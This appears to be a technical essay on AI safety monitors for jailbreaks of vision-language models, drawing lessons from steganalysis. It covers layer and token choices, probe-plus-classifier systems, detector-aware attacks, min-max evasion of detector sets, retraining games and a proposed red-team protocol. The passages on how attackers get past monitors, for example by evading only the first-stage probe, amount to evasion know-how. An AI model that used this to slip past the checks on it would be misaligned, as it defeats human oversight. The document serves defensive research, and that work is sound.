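Retraining closes a gap only after someone has found it. Steganalysts also tried to leave fewer gaps by measuring far more features and combining many classifiers. The designer of an activation monitor could similarly use more layers, more tokens, nonlinear statistics or measurements from outside the protected model, and could run several detectors instead of one. Most of the evidence on these options comes from static attacks, but two studies from 2026 also include attackers who tried to evade the detector.

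### More layers

Adding layers improved one monitor but made another, HiddenDetect, worse. When Jiang and colleagues used all layers instead of layers 16 to 29, HiddenDetect's AUROC on FigStep images fell from 0.830 to 0.640. The layers outside that range did no better than chance on their own.

HiddenDetect gives every layer the same weight in this test, so a layer without any signal still adds its noise to the total. Suppose that k layers each separate attacks from benign inputs by g standard deviations, that m further layers don't separate them at all, and that all the scores vary independently. The total then separates the two groups by

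kg / √(k + m).

LLaVA has 32 layers, so k is 14 and m is 18. Adding the 18 uninformative layers multiplies the separation by √(14/32), or 0.66. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC falls from 0.830 to about 0.74. The actual fall was larger, so the other layers probably added more noise than this example assumes.

Adding layers can lower the AUROC even when they carry some signal. This happened on the other two test sets, where the remaining layers alone did better than chance. In the example, the 18 extra layers improve an equally weighted total only if their average gap is at least 40 per cent of the chosen layers' average gap.

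A trained monitor can avoid this problem by giving weak layers little weight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes such a monitor for the company's own language model, Claude. The researchers joined the activations of all layers into one vector and trained a linear probe on it, a classifier with one learned weight for each number. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1 per cent of a collection of real chatbot conversations. With all layers, about 1.4 per cent of the attacks got through, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. These attacks were static, since people had written them before the probe existed.

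### When extra features lower accuracy

A trained detector has to estimate its weights from examples, and each additional weight brings its own estimation error. Suppose the designer has n benign and n malicious examples with d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true averages of the two groups lie a distance Δ apart. Like NEARSIDE, the detector uses the difference between the two sample averages as its direction. Each entry of that difference has an error with variance 2/n, so the separation along the estimated direction is roughly

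Δ² / √(Δ² + 2d/n).

The table shows the resulting error rate for Δ = 3 at the best threshold, assuming that the first 256 features contain all the useful information and the rest only noise. The last row corresponds to all 32 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer.

| Features | 1,000 examples of each kind | 100,000 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 4,096 | 13.9% | 6.8% |
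| 131,072 | 39.2% | 9.3% |

Extra features can still help if they add enough signal. With 1,000 examples of each class, going from 4,096 to 8,192 features lowers the error only if the new features alone separate the classes by at least 1.6 standard deviations.

Hua and colleagues trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs, which puts their experiment in the left-hand column. Their MCD score also needs a covariance matrix for each dataset. With 4,096 features, each matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. They compared their learned compression with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not those directions are related to harm.

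| Features for MCD | LLaVA, AUROC | LLaVA, accuracy | InternVL3, AUROC | InternVL3, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, learned | 0.986 | 91.0% | 0.950 | 88.7% |
| 256, from PCA | 0.962 | 87.7% | 0.832 | 55.8% |
| All 4,096 for LLaVA, all for InternVL3 | 0.950 | 79.1% | 0.810 | 50.6% |

On InternVL3 without compression, the scores still ranked inputs fairly well, but the threshold chosen on the training data was almost useless. The nearest-neighbour score, KCD, needs no covariance matrix and was less affected. On LLaVA, KCD did about as well with all 4,096 numbers as with any PCA version, but the learned compression was better than both.

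Cunningham and colleagues probably had enough data to avoid this problem, since their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training set. A designer with only a few hundred known attacks is likely to get better results from a few well-chosen layers than from all of them.

### More token positions

Averaging over tokens has the same drawback as averaging over layers. Averaging all tokens greatly reduced the AUROC of Hua and colleagues' monitors at layer 16 of LLaVA. Averaging only the last five gave AUROCs of 0.908 for KCD and 0.925 for MCD, still well below those for the last token alone.

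The probe for Claude scores every token while the model writes its answer, without averaging all the positions together, so it can stop an answer that begins with a refusal and later turns harmful.

But scoring every token gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smooth the score, averaging it over 16 neighbouring tokens in training and using a running average in operation. They also had to deal with labels that apply only to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences, and a standard training method would teach the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious. The researchers instead weight the error at position t by

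w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j),

where z_t is the smoothed score and the sum runs over all positions. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, their weights are 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. The probe can therefore rate the harmless beginning as harmless at almost no cost, while a single confident false alarm in a benign exchange has a large effect on training. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

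### Features from outside the protected model

A monitor can also use a separate model that represents images and text. Hua and colleagues tried FLAVA, a general-purpose model of this kind. In an easier test, they trained on ordinary questions about pictures and flagged inputs that were far from them. The AUROC was 0.977 with FLAVA's features and 0.994 with LLaVA's activations. On their harder mixed benchmark, the FLAVA detectors reached only 0.598 and 0.617.

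Hua and colleagues conclude that a detector needs the protected model's own activations. But in the harder test, they gave FLAVA's features only to simple classifiers, without the learned compression they used for the activations. Contrastive scoring raised the AUROC of a detector based on CLIP, another outside model, from 0.789 to 0.915. Outside features therefore seem weaker than activations, but not as weak as the FLAVA results suggest.

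An outside detector could also be useful alongside a monitor, even if it is less accurate, as long as the two make different mistakes. Hua and colleagues did not test this.

### Combining several detectors

How much a combination restricts an attacker depends on the rule that turns several scores into one decision.

| Combination | What has to stay low to avoid an alarm |
|---|---|
| Average of linear scores from one activation | One projection of that activation |
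| Average of linear scores from several layers | One projection of all those layers together |
| Average that includes nonlinear scores or other kinds of detector | One total, which is not a projection |
| Alarm if any detector fires | Every score separately |

Any number of linear probes on one activation together act as a single direction, as do the steganalysis ensembles in *Modeling and Extending the Ensemble Classifier for Steganalysis of Digital Images*.

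Summing linear probes on different layers also gives a single linear score, but over the layers' concatenated activations. Because each layer is a nonlinear function of the one before, in general no direction in a single layer gives the same score. Nonlinear ensemble members can detect patterns that no direction captures, such as an unusual distance from the benign average.

Averaging, though, lets a low score offset a high one. Suppose two monitors each have a threshold of 2, and an attack scores 3 on one and −1 on the other. The average is 1, so the attack passes. If either monitor can raise the alarm on its own, the operator catches the attack.

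### The cost of letting any detector raise the alarm

The stricter rule also adds up the detectors' false alarms. If ten independent detectors each flag 1 per cent of benign inputs, the chance that at least one of them flags a given input is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096,

or 9.6 per cent. Real detectors tend to share some of their mistakes, which lowers the figure. If all ten always fired on the same inputs, it would stay at 1 per cent, but the extra detectors would then be useless.

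To bring the total false-alarm rate back to 1 per cent, the operator has to lower each independent detector's rate to about 0.1 per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means raising each threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the benign average. The next table compares the result with a single threshold on the average of the ten scores, also set for 1 per cent false alarms.

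| Attack | Caught by the average | Caught if any detector can fire |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one score by 3 standard deviations | 8% | 47% |
| Raises all ten scores by 1 standard deviation | 80% | 17% |

Averaging works better when an attack leaves many faint traces, as in the earlier example with 36 directions, while the stricter rule works better for an attack that one detector picks up clearly and the others miss. An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect could use both rules and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

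Requiring an input to pass every detector does not guarantee security. In 2017 Li and Li built a chain of classifiers on the internal layers of an image-recognition network. The chain rejected an image if any classifier flagged it, but other researchers later showed that attacks could get past it. If the detectors all measure similar things, one change to the input may be enough to evade them all.

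### A probe combined with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues combined two different kinds of detector in the system they built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The linear probe scores every exchange from the model's own activations. When its score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second language model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The final score is

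z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The researchers had earlier compared the errors of several detectors on their collection of attacks. The scores of the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers of different sizes. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than either alone. They chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used for testing, which inflates the results somewhat, but equal weights did nearly as well.

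The design adds little computation because the probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Nearly all the added computation therefore comes from running the second stage on the exchanges that the probe passes on, about 5.5 per cent of traffic. In their previous two-stage system, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much computation as the second, and it passed on about 10 per cent. Relative to running the second stage on all traffic, the old design used 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 as much computation and the new one uses 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold saving that they report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts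 the extra computation at about 1 per cent of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The company tested each system by offering rewards to people who could break it. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
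|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. This is better evidence about adaptive attackers than any published test of monitors for vision-language models, because the attackers could see which attempts failed and change their approach.

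The table suggests that the probe cut computation to an eighth without an obvious loss of security, but it does not show that the probe made the system more secure. At the two-stage system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 48 per cent of the time, and even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen 12 per cent of the time. The protected models and the reward rules also changed between tests.

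The final system refused 0.05 per cent of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month, including any it was right to refuse, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is very low. Anthropic compares this with 0.38 per cent for the original version of its classifiers, but most of the improvement came before the probe was added. The two systems that examined whole exchanges without using a probe refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

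Unlike averaging the two scores, the two-stage arrangement lets an attacker succeed by evading the probe alone, because inputs that the probe rates as harmless never reach the classifier. The low first threshold makes the probe harder to evade. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a probe that sends 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier has its threshold 1.6 standard deviations above the average. A probe that made the final decision, with 0.05 per cent false alarms, would need a threshold 3.3 standard deviations above the average. An attacker must therefore bring the score much closer to the benign average than if the probe worked alone.

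Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The red-teaming is consistent with this for attackers who can only send queries, but it did not include attackers with the model's weights. Activation monitors in open models have been evaded, so the argument has limits. Experts outside the reward programme also broke the earlier two-stage system on all the questions, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no separate results for attacks that use images.

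### Steganalysis features on the image itself

A defender of a vision-language model can also inspect the image's pixels. In 2018, *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* applied two steganalysis feature sets, SPAM and the spatial rich model, to pixels. Its detectors used either set with an ensemble of Fisher discriminants and accurately detected static attacks on image classifiers.

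The paper argues that an attacker could not easily adapt to this detector because it is not a neural network. But HUGO and MOD had already evaded detectors built on hand-made features, so avoiding neural networks does not by itself make a detector hard to adapt to. The paper also proposes training one detector for each common attack and running them all, which would cause the false-alarm problem described above if any one of them could reject an image.

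Schöttle and colleagues combined their pixel filter with the image classifier it was meant to protect. Images the filter did not flag went to the classifier, which had to recognise the digit. The filter works best when the attack makes large changes to the image, while a classifier hardened by training on attacks works best when the changes are small. Together they flagged or correctly classified at least 96 per cent of the attacked images at every strength tested. These were the same static attacks as before, which did not take the filter into account.

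These methods are well suited to detecting small, scattered changes because they measure how well each pixel fits its surroundings. The filter predicts a pixel by adding half of each neighbour above, below, left and right, then subtracting a quarter of each neighbour at the corners. If an attack raises one pixel to 208 in a flat area where every pixel is 200, that pixel differs from its prediction by 8.

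Now suppose someone draws a thick black letter on the same background. Inside a stroke, every pixel is 0 and so is every prediction. Along a straight vertical edge, a background pixel has three neighbours with the value 0, all on one side. Its prediction is ½ × 600 − ¼ × 400 = 200, which matches its actual value. The filter responds only at corners, curves and the ends of strokes, and it would respond the same way to the lettering in a harmless screenshot. Schöttle and colleagues also note that their method cannot reliably detect changes to large connected areas.

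Richer features would not solve this problem. They might reveal that someone pasted text onto a photograph, but a recipe and a forbidden request in the same typeface have nearly the same pixel statistics. To catch such attacks, the detector has to measure what the text means. Steganalysis features could still serve as an additional check for adversarial images, which often contain larger changes than stego images. Neither 2018 study tested these features on jailbreaks of a vision-language model.

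### Response profiles

A newer detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), uses models like CLIP to compare each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It summarises the 70 similarity scores in 43 features and passes these to a small neural network.

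Some features record how strongly the image matches each category. Others compare these scores with those of clean images, or measure how much the scores change when the detector shifts, blurs or slightly recolours the image. Another group measures how much scores differ between related prompts, by linking each prompt to its closest neighbours and adding up the squared differences across the links. If an image scores 0.30 for "dog" and 0.28 for "puppy", that link adds 0.0004. If an attack lowers the "puppy" score to 0.10, the link adds 0.04, a hundred times as much.

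Like a rich model, the detector improves as its designers add different kinds of measurement, though the later additions help less. The following results are for one type of attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

| Features | Number | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 30 | 74.1% |
| Categories and links between prompts | 38 | 84.0% |
| Categories, links and stability | 40 | 92.2% |
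| All | 43 | 92.9% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained the detector on one attack and tested it on four others, and the AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.998. More unusually, they then generated attacks that took the detector into account, and did the same for four simpler detectors based on distances and densities in the model's image vectors.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Static attack | Detector-aware attack | Best simpler detector, detector-aware attack |
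|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.741 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.708 |
| Warping | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.651 |

The richer profile kept its advantage over the simpler detectors, which supports the steganalysts' approach, but it lost much of its accuracy. Its average AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.793, which corresponds to a rise in P_E from about 4 to 28 per cent if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. These figures are only a rough estimate of the loss because the static and detector-aware results come from separate experiments. A more thorough attack might also increase the loss.

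The detector is also slower, taking 29 milliseconds per image compared with about 6 for the simpler methods, because it has to encode the original image and three altered copies. All the attacks in the study were designed to make a model misclassify an image. Response profiles have therefore been tested on adversarial images but only proposed for jailbreaks, and a picture of a written request might produce a perfectly consistent profile.

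### Predicting where the attacker made changes

Steganalysts improved their rich models by giving more weight to pixels that the embedder was likely to change. The 2018 detector for adversarial images has a direct counterpart. Attacks that follow a classifier's gradient tend to change the pixels that affect its decision most, so the detector chooses L wrong classes at random and calculates how sensitive the classifier's error for each class is to every pixel. It scales these sensitivities to lie between 0 and 1 and averages them:

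P = (1/L) Σ scaled |∂J(X, y_i)/∂X|,

where J is the classifier's error when y_i is the target class for image X. If a pixel has scaled sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.7 for two classes, its estimated chance of a change is 0.8, and features from that location get more weight. The defender can calculate this map without knowing which class the attacker chose.

The closest method to maxSRM tested on activations is JDJN, the monitor by Gan and colleagues. It keeps the numbers whose removal would have restored a refusal in known jailbreaks, so it focuses on where those attacks take effect. But it chooses these numbers once, from past attacks, whereas maxSRM estimates new probabilities for every image.

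A closer analogue would calculate, for each new input, which activations or parts of the image most influence whether the model refuses, and weight the monitor's features accordingly. None of the monitors described here does this. It would require an extra backward pass through the model, which takes more compute than a projection. Its success would also depend on how predictable the attacker is. A steganalyst who has the embedding algorithm can repeat its calculations almost exactly, but jailbreaks have no common algorithm, and an image made from scratch to carry written instructions has no original pixels for the attacker to have changed.

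## Retraining, secrecy and who moves last

Richer features make a detector harder to evade, but an attacker can study any detector that stays the same for long enough. Steganalysts therefore treat their detectors as temporary. They train a new one for each new embedding algorithm and judge the algorithm by how well it withstands that detector.

### A new detector for every embedding algorithm

Embedding algorithms leave different traces, so a detector trained on one algorithm may miss another. Training a new detector is straightforward because, under Kerckhoffs's principle, the steganalyst knows the algorithm and can make as many training images as she needs. Evading an existing detector may therefore show only that the detector is out of date.

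Tang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Based Adversarial Embedding for Image Steganography*, measured how much difference retraining makes. Their algorithm, ADV-EMB, targets one neural network. It starts from J-UNIWARD's costs and adjusts some of them so that the changes that carry the message also tend to lower the network's score. They compared a steganalyst who keeps the old network with one who retrains it on the new stego images. The table shows the average of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates at 0.4 bpac.

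| Embedding algorithm | Old network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD | 18% | 19% |
| ADV-EMB | 58.5% | 25.8% |

The error can exceed 50 per cent because the old network, with its threshold unchanged, missed almost all of the new stego images and still flagged about 17 per cent of covers. ADV-EMB raised the error by 40 percentage points before retraining, but by only about 7 after. That is still a useful gain for the embedder, who could hide 0.4 bpac at roughly the same risk as J-UNIWARD at 0.3.

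ADV-EMB adapts each image only as much as it needs to. When Tang and colleagues made it adapt more, it evaded the old network more often, but the retrained network detected it more easily. MOD had the same weakness, since its close fit to one detector's features made it easier for another detector to find.

Retraining can also make a detector forget. Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding*, varied the strength of the adaptation from 0 (ordinary S-UNIWARD) to 1 and trained a separate network for each strength. At a strength of 0.10, the networks missed these shares of the stego images:

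| Stego images | Network trained on ordinary images | Network trained on adapted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0% | 96.8% |
| Adapted | 91.7% | 36.1% |

The network trained on adapted images missed nearly all the ordinary ones, partly because it flagged far fewer images of any kind. It flagged only about 4 per cent of covers, for example, while the other network flagged 18 per cent. Still, if a steganalyst had replaced her old network with the new one, the embedder could have safely returned to the old algorithm.

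A network trained on weakly adapted images (strength 0.05) was a better compromise. Its average error did not exceed 37.8 per cent at any strength, while the error of the network trained on ordinary images reached 58.7 per cent. Shi and colleagues improved detection further by training on a mixture of strengths.

A steganalyst trained only on the latest attacks does not always forget earlier ones. Tang and colleagues let the embedder and the steganalyst take turns adapting to each other for three rounds. The network trained only on third-round images had an error of 26.9 per cent on images from the first round, 30.6 per cent on those from the second and 27.8 per cent on those from the third. The traces left by embedding had apparently stayed similar from round to round. A steganalyst can't count on this, so it is safer to keep earlier attacks in the training set.

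### Embedders who plan for retraining

An embedder can also expect the steganalyst to retrain and prepare for it. Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, proposed that she play both sides herself before sending anything. She keeps a set F of all the detectors she has trained so far, and for each cover she looks for the stego image y that achieves

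min over y of ( max over f in F of f(y) ),

where f(y) is the score that detector f gives the image, and y must carry the message. This is the min-max objective: she makes the highest score as low as possible. She then trains a new detector on the resulting images, adds it to F and starts again.

Suppose that F holds three detectors, each of which flags scores above 0.5, and that the embedder has three candidate images.

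| Candidate | Oldest detector | Middle detector | Latest detector | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

She chooses B, which passes all three detectors. An embedder who considered only the latest detector would choose A, which both older detectors would catch.

In the 2019 study, this procedure raised the error of the XuNet network on J-UNIWARD images from 7 to 20 per cent. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, from 2021, reports a similar rise for JPEG images at quality 75, from 7.1 to 20.7 per cent over eight rounds. At quality 95, the error rose from 23.4 to 49.2 per cent in three rounds, which is close to guessing.

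These embedders created the images with ADV-EMB, which can adapt to only one detector at a time. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *Backpack*, found that ADV-EMB's images usually evaded the latest detector while older detectors still caught them, as with candidate A. Their own method, Backpack, adapts to the whole set of detectors. They ran both methods for seven rounds against XuNet at quality 75 and 0.4 bpac, and also measured the errors of three detectors that the embedder had not used: the neural network SRNet and two classifiers based on hand-made features, DCTR and GFR.

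| Embedding method | XuNet | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD, before the first round | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| ADV-EMB, after seven rounds | 22.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| Backpack, after seven rounds | 47.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

The 47.6 per cent is the error of a XuNet trained after the seventh round, so retraining the same kind of network no longer helped the steganalyst much. But SRNet was still right about 84 per cent of the time. Anyone who tested Backpack with XuNet alone would have concluded that its images were almost undetectable. The embedder gained against every detector, including the three she had not used, but most against the one she had prepared for.

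Keeping old detectors therefore helps the steganalyst against an embedder who adapts only to the newest one. It does not guarantee detection, since Backpack's images evaded six generations of XuNet at once. Evading many detectors at once takes the embedder a lot of computing time. When Bernard and colleagues added SRNet and a third kind of network to the loop, preparing one image in the third round took about 16 minutes on a graphics processor. From the fourth round, the networks no longer fitted in memory, so the researchers had to drop the oldest ones.

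Some traces are also hard to remove, however many rounds the embedder plays. At JPEG quality 100, a detector can measure how far the decompressed pixels lie from whole numbers. A XuNet that used these rounding errors had an error rate of only 0.03 per cent at 0.1 bpac. Bernard and colleagues judged that payload too high for their procedure and cut it to 0.01 bpac, where four rounds raised the error rate from 6.0 to 36.4 per cent. Against a strong enough detector, the embedder's best response may be to send a much shorter message.

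### The order of moves as a game

Each side could keep responding to the other's last move indefinitely. Game theory offers a way to calculate where such a contest might settle. Andrew Ker used it to study an embedder who can spread a message over several images while the steganalyst tries to tell whether any of them contains hidden data. He concluded that the embedder should either spread the message as thinly as possible or concentrate it as much as possible.

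In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Content-Adaptive Steganography*, Schöttle and Böhme used game theory to study where in an image to hide a message. If the steganalyst can work out which locations look safest to the embedder, always using them may be less secure than choosing at random. Schöttle and Böhme therefore looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. These strategies can be mixed, meaning that a player chooses among several options with fixed probabilities.

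Published error rates for nsF5 and MOD form a small game of this kind. The embedder chooses nsF5 or MOD, and the steganalyst chooses the CC-PEV or IBC+EM feature set. The entries are P_E values at 0.10 bpac, from the study in which Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub showed MOD's weakness.

| | CC-PEV features | IBC+EM features |
|---|---|---|
| nsF5 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| MOD | 0.412 | 0.022 |

The embedder wants a high error and the steganalyst a low one. Suppose the embedder must commit first and the steganalyst sees her choice. If she picks MOD, the steganalyst uses IBC+EM and the error is 0.022. If she picks nsF5, the steganalyst uses CC-PEV and the error is 0.178, so the embedder picks nsF5.

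If the steganalyst commits first, she chooses IBC+EM. The embedder then uses nsF5, and the error is 0.238. If she chose CC-PEV instead, the embedder would use MOD and the error would rise to 0.412.

If neither side sees the other's choice, both should choose at random. The embedder uses nsF5 with a probability p that makes the expected error the same for both feature sets:

0.178p + 0.412(1 − p) = 0.238p + 0.022(1 − p).

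This gives p = 0.39/0.45, or about 0.87. Similarly, the steganalyst makes the embedder indifferent between nsF5 and MOD by using CC-PEV with probability 0.48. The expected error is then about 0.209, whatever the other side does.

| Order of moves | P_E | Mistakes on 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images |
|---|---|---|
| Embedder commits first | 0.178 | 356 |
| Both choose in secret, at random | 0.209 | 418 |
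| Steganalyst commits first | 0.238 | 476 |

In this game, the steganalyst makes 58 fewer mistakes if she keeps her choice secret than if she announces it, and 120 fewer if she moves last. Being able to respond therefore helps her about twice as much as secrecy does.

Real steganalysts and embedders have many more options than the game allows. A steganalyst could run both detectors or join the two feature sets, which might lower the error below either entry in a row. But each entry is for a detector trained on the algorithm in that row. If the embedder picks her algorithm at random, the steganalyst doesn't know which one to train for, so the error may be higher than the table shows. P_E is also the error at the best threshold in each case, with false alarms and missed detections weighted equally.

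The exact values also depend on the entries. In the earlier comparison of the two algorithms, the error for nsF5 was 0.38 on an enlarged feature set. If 0.38 replaced 0.238, the three results would be 0.178, 0.258 and 0.38. The order would stay the same, but secrecy and moving last would both be worth more.

The game treats one side's gain as the other's loss, although an embedder doesn't care about false alarms. Shi and colleagues prove that this simplification is harmless in their own game, where the embedder wants only to maximise missed detections. The detector alone determines how often covers cause false alarms, so for any given detector, the embedder's choice that produces the most missed detections also produces the highest total error.

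### How fast an operator can retrain

An operator can retrain an activation monitor much faster than a steganalyst can train a neural network. At NEARSIDE's speed on LLaVA, for example, computing the activations for its 500 training pairs would take less than two and a half minutes, and averaging them takes almost no time.

The monitors that Hua and colleagues tested needed only five to ten examples to recover from their failure on multi-turn attacks. But those attacks did not adapt afterwards, so the operator moved last. In the Backpack experiments, by contrast, the embedder responded to each new detector with new images.

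Finding examples of successful attacks will probably take longer than retraining the monitor on them. If an operator notices one in every hundred successful attacks, about 1,000 will have succeeded by the time it has ten examples. The operator can shorten the wait by employing people to attack its monitor before anyone else does.

Who moves last therefore depends on the time period. The attacker moves last on any single request, because the monitor is already in place. Over several weeks, the operator of a hosted service can respond to what it has found by replacing the monitor for all users at once. An operator who cannot update a monitor after release must commit first and permanently, like the steganalyst in the last row of the game. Its monitor would have to withstand every later attack without retraining.

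### What secrecy and random choice can add

Secrecy matters most while the operator cannot yet respond. A monitor's design is a poor thing to keep secret because designs are often public (Hua and colleagues released their code) and hard to replace once they leak. The training examples, the random initialization and the choice among several monitors are more like a cryptographic key, because the operator can change them easily.

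However, a secret that never changes can leak through its effects. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues had ADV-EMB adapt the same 30 per cent of positions in every image. The steganalyst's network wasn't told which positions these were, but it apparently learned them from the examples, because after retraining it detected the images much better than when the positions varied from image to image. Attackers can also learn from a monitor's decisions, so an operator should assume that a fixed secret loses value as people use the service.

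An operator could also pick one of several monitors at random for each request. In the small game, picking at random protects the steganalyst from an embedder who prepares for one particular detector. But she can use only one detector per image, while an operator can run several projections of the same activation with almost no extra computation.

Suppose an attack raises one monitor's score by 3 standard deviations and leaves another's unchanged. Suppose also that the two monitors' benign scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the operator accepts a total false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

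| Rule | Threshold, in standard deviations | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Use one of the two monitors at random | 2.33 | 38% |
| Run both and flag if either fires | 2.58 | 67% |

Running both is clearly better here. Random choice makes more sense for detectors that need a lot of compute, such as separate language models, when the operator cannot run all of them on every request. Neither rule helps against an input that passes both monitors.

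Backpack's results suggest another use for secrecy. SRNet kept most of its accuracy because the embedder had not prepared for it. An operator could likewise reserve one kind of detector for reviewing past traffic. Because this detector would never block a request, attackers would get no feedback from it, and it could find some attacks that the live monitor missed. The operator could then use those attacks for retraining. The protection would be partial, since SRNet's error still rose from 6.0 to 15.6 per cent.

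### A fair test for an activation monitor

A monitor's detection rate on existing attacks corresponds to the steganalyst's result before the embedder responds. The steganographic experiments suggest a more informative test:

1. The developer publishes the monitor's design and gives the evaluator access to a working copy. The developer also sets a threshold that produces an acceptable rate of false alarms on ordinary requests.
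2. The evaluator looks for attacks that pass the monitor, within a stated budget of time and attempts, and counts only those that actually obtain a forbidden answer.
3. The developer retrains the monitor on some of these attacks and measures its error on the rest, as well as on attacks from all earlier rounds.
4. The evaluator adapts again to the retrained monitor, and the two repeat the process.
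5. Each round's report gives the error before and after retraining, at several attack strengths, for the monitor and for a different kind of detector that the evaluator has never used.

The evaluator can share the attacks with the developer privately, since other readers need only the error rates.

Testing on attacks from earlier rounds guards against the forgetting that Shi and colleagues measured. The test attacks should also differ from the retraining attacks by more than a few words or pixels, or the monitor may only be recognising near copies. Tang and colleagues took a similar precaution by training the targeted network on one set of photographs and embedding messages in another.

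The separate detector shows whether the attacks have become harder to detect in general or only for one kind of monitor. If the evaluator adapts to monitors based on a single direction, the separate detector could be a classifier that uses several layers, or a language model that reads the whole exchange. The developer should retrain this detector on the new attacks in every round, but the evaluator must not adapt to it. If the monitor's error is high and the separate detector's is low, the result would resemble Backpack's results for XuNet and SRNet. It would mean that the attacks still leave evidence but the monitor measures the wrong things. If both errors are high, retraining or replacing the monitor is unlikely to be enough.

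Steganographers measure attack strength by payload, and results at one payload may not hold at another. Bernard and colleagues used embedding costs that Backpack had optimised for 0.4 bpac to hide shorter messages. At 0.1 and 0.2 bpac, the images were easier to detect than J-UNIWARD's, although shorter messages are normally harder to detect. An evaluator of jailbreak detectors can vary how much an image may change, how many attempts an attacker gets, or how complete the forbidden answer has to be, since jailbreaks have no payload.

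Attacks and retraining have no natural last round. The 2019 min-max study proves that its procedure converges, but in *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* success depends on a sufficiently rich set of detectors, and no one has shown that the corresponding process for jailbreaks would converge. The developer and the evaluator should therefore agree on the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise, the developer could stop right after a successful retraining, or the evaluator right after a successful attack.

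## Unfamiliar benign inputs, false alarms and rare attacks

A threshold that gives few false alarms in a developer's tests may give many once the detector is in use, because users send kinds of harmless input missing from the tests. Steganalysts have known about this problem for nearly twenty years. Photographs from two cameras often differ far more from each other than a photograph differs from a copy of itself containing a hidden message.

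### Why a new source can look like a hidden message

Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, review more than 100 papers on source mismatch. They define a source by everything that goes into producing the cover image, including the camera, its settings and any later processing. Differences in source matter little in most uses of machine learning, since a dog is still recognizable in a sharpened photo. In steganalysis, however, the signal from embedding is so weak that a change of source can overwhelm it.

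Suppose a detector uses one noise feature and flags any image that scores above 10.2. For one camera, the feature averages 10.0 in covers and 10.4 in stego images. If a second camera sharpens its images, the averages might be 11.0 and 11.4, and the detector would flag nearly all of its images. If a third camera smooths its images, the averages might be 9.0 and 9.4, and the detector would miss nearly every stego image. Setting a new threshold for each camera would solve both problems, but it would not help with a fourth source in which the feature has the same average for covers and stego images.

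The BOSS contest made steganalysts take the problem seriously. The organisers included test images from a camera that was missing from the training set, and every competitor did worse on them.

### The ALASKA contests

The first ALASKA contest, which ended in March 2019, tested steganalysts on much more varied images. *Modern Steganalysis*, a lecture by Yousfi, a member of the winning team, lists four embedding algorithms, JPEG qualities from 60 to 100, several image sizes and random combinations of resizing, sharpening and noise removal. The organisers ranked competitors by the share of stego images they missed at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The table shows the final results published by ALASKA (2019).

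| Team | Missed at 5% false alarms | P_E | False alarms when catching half of the stego images |
|---|---|---|---|
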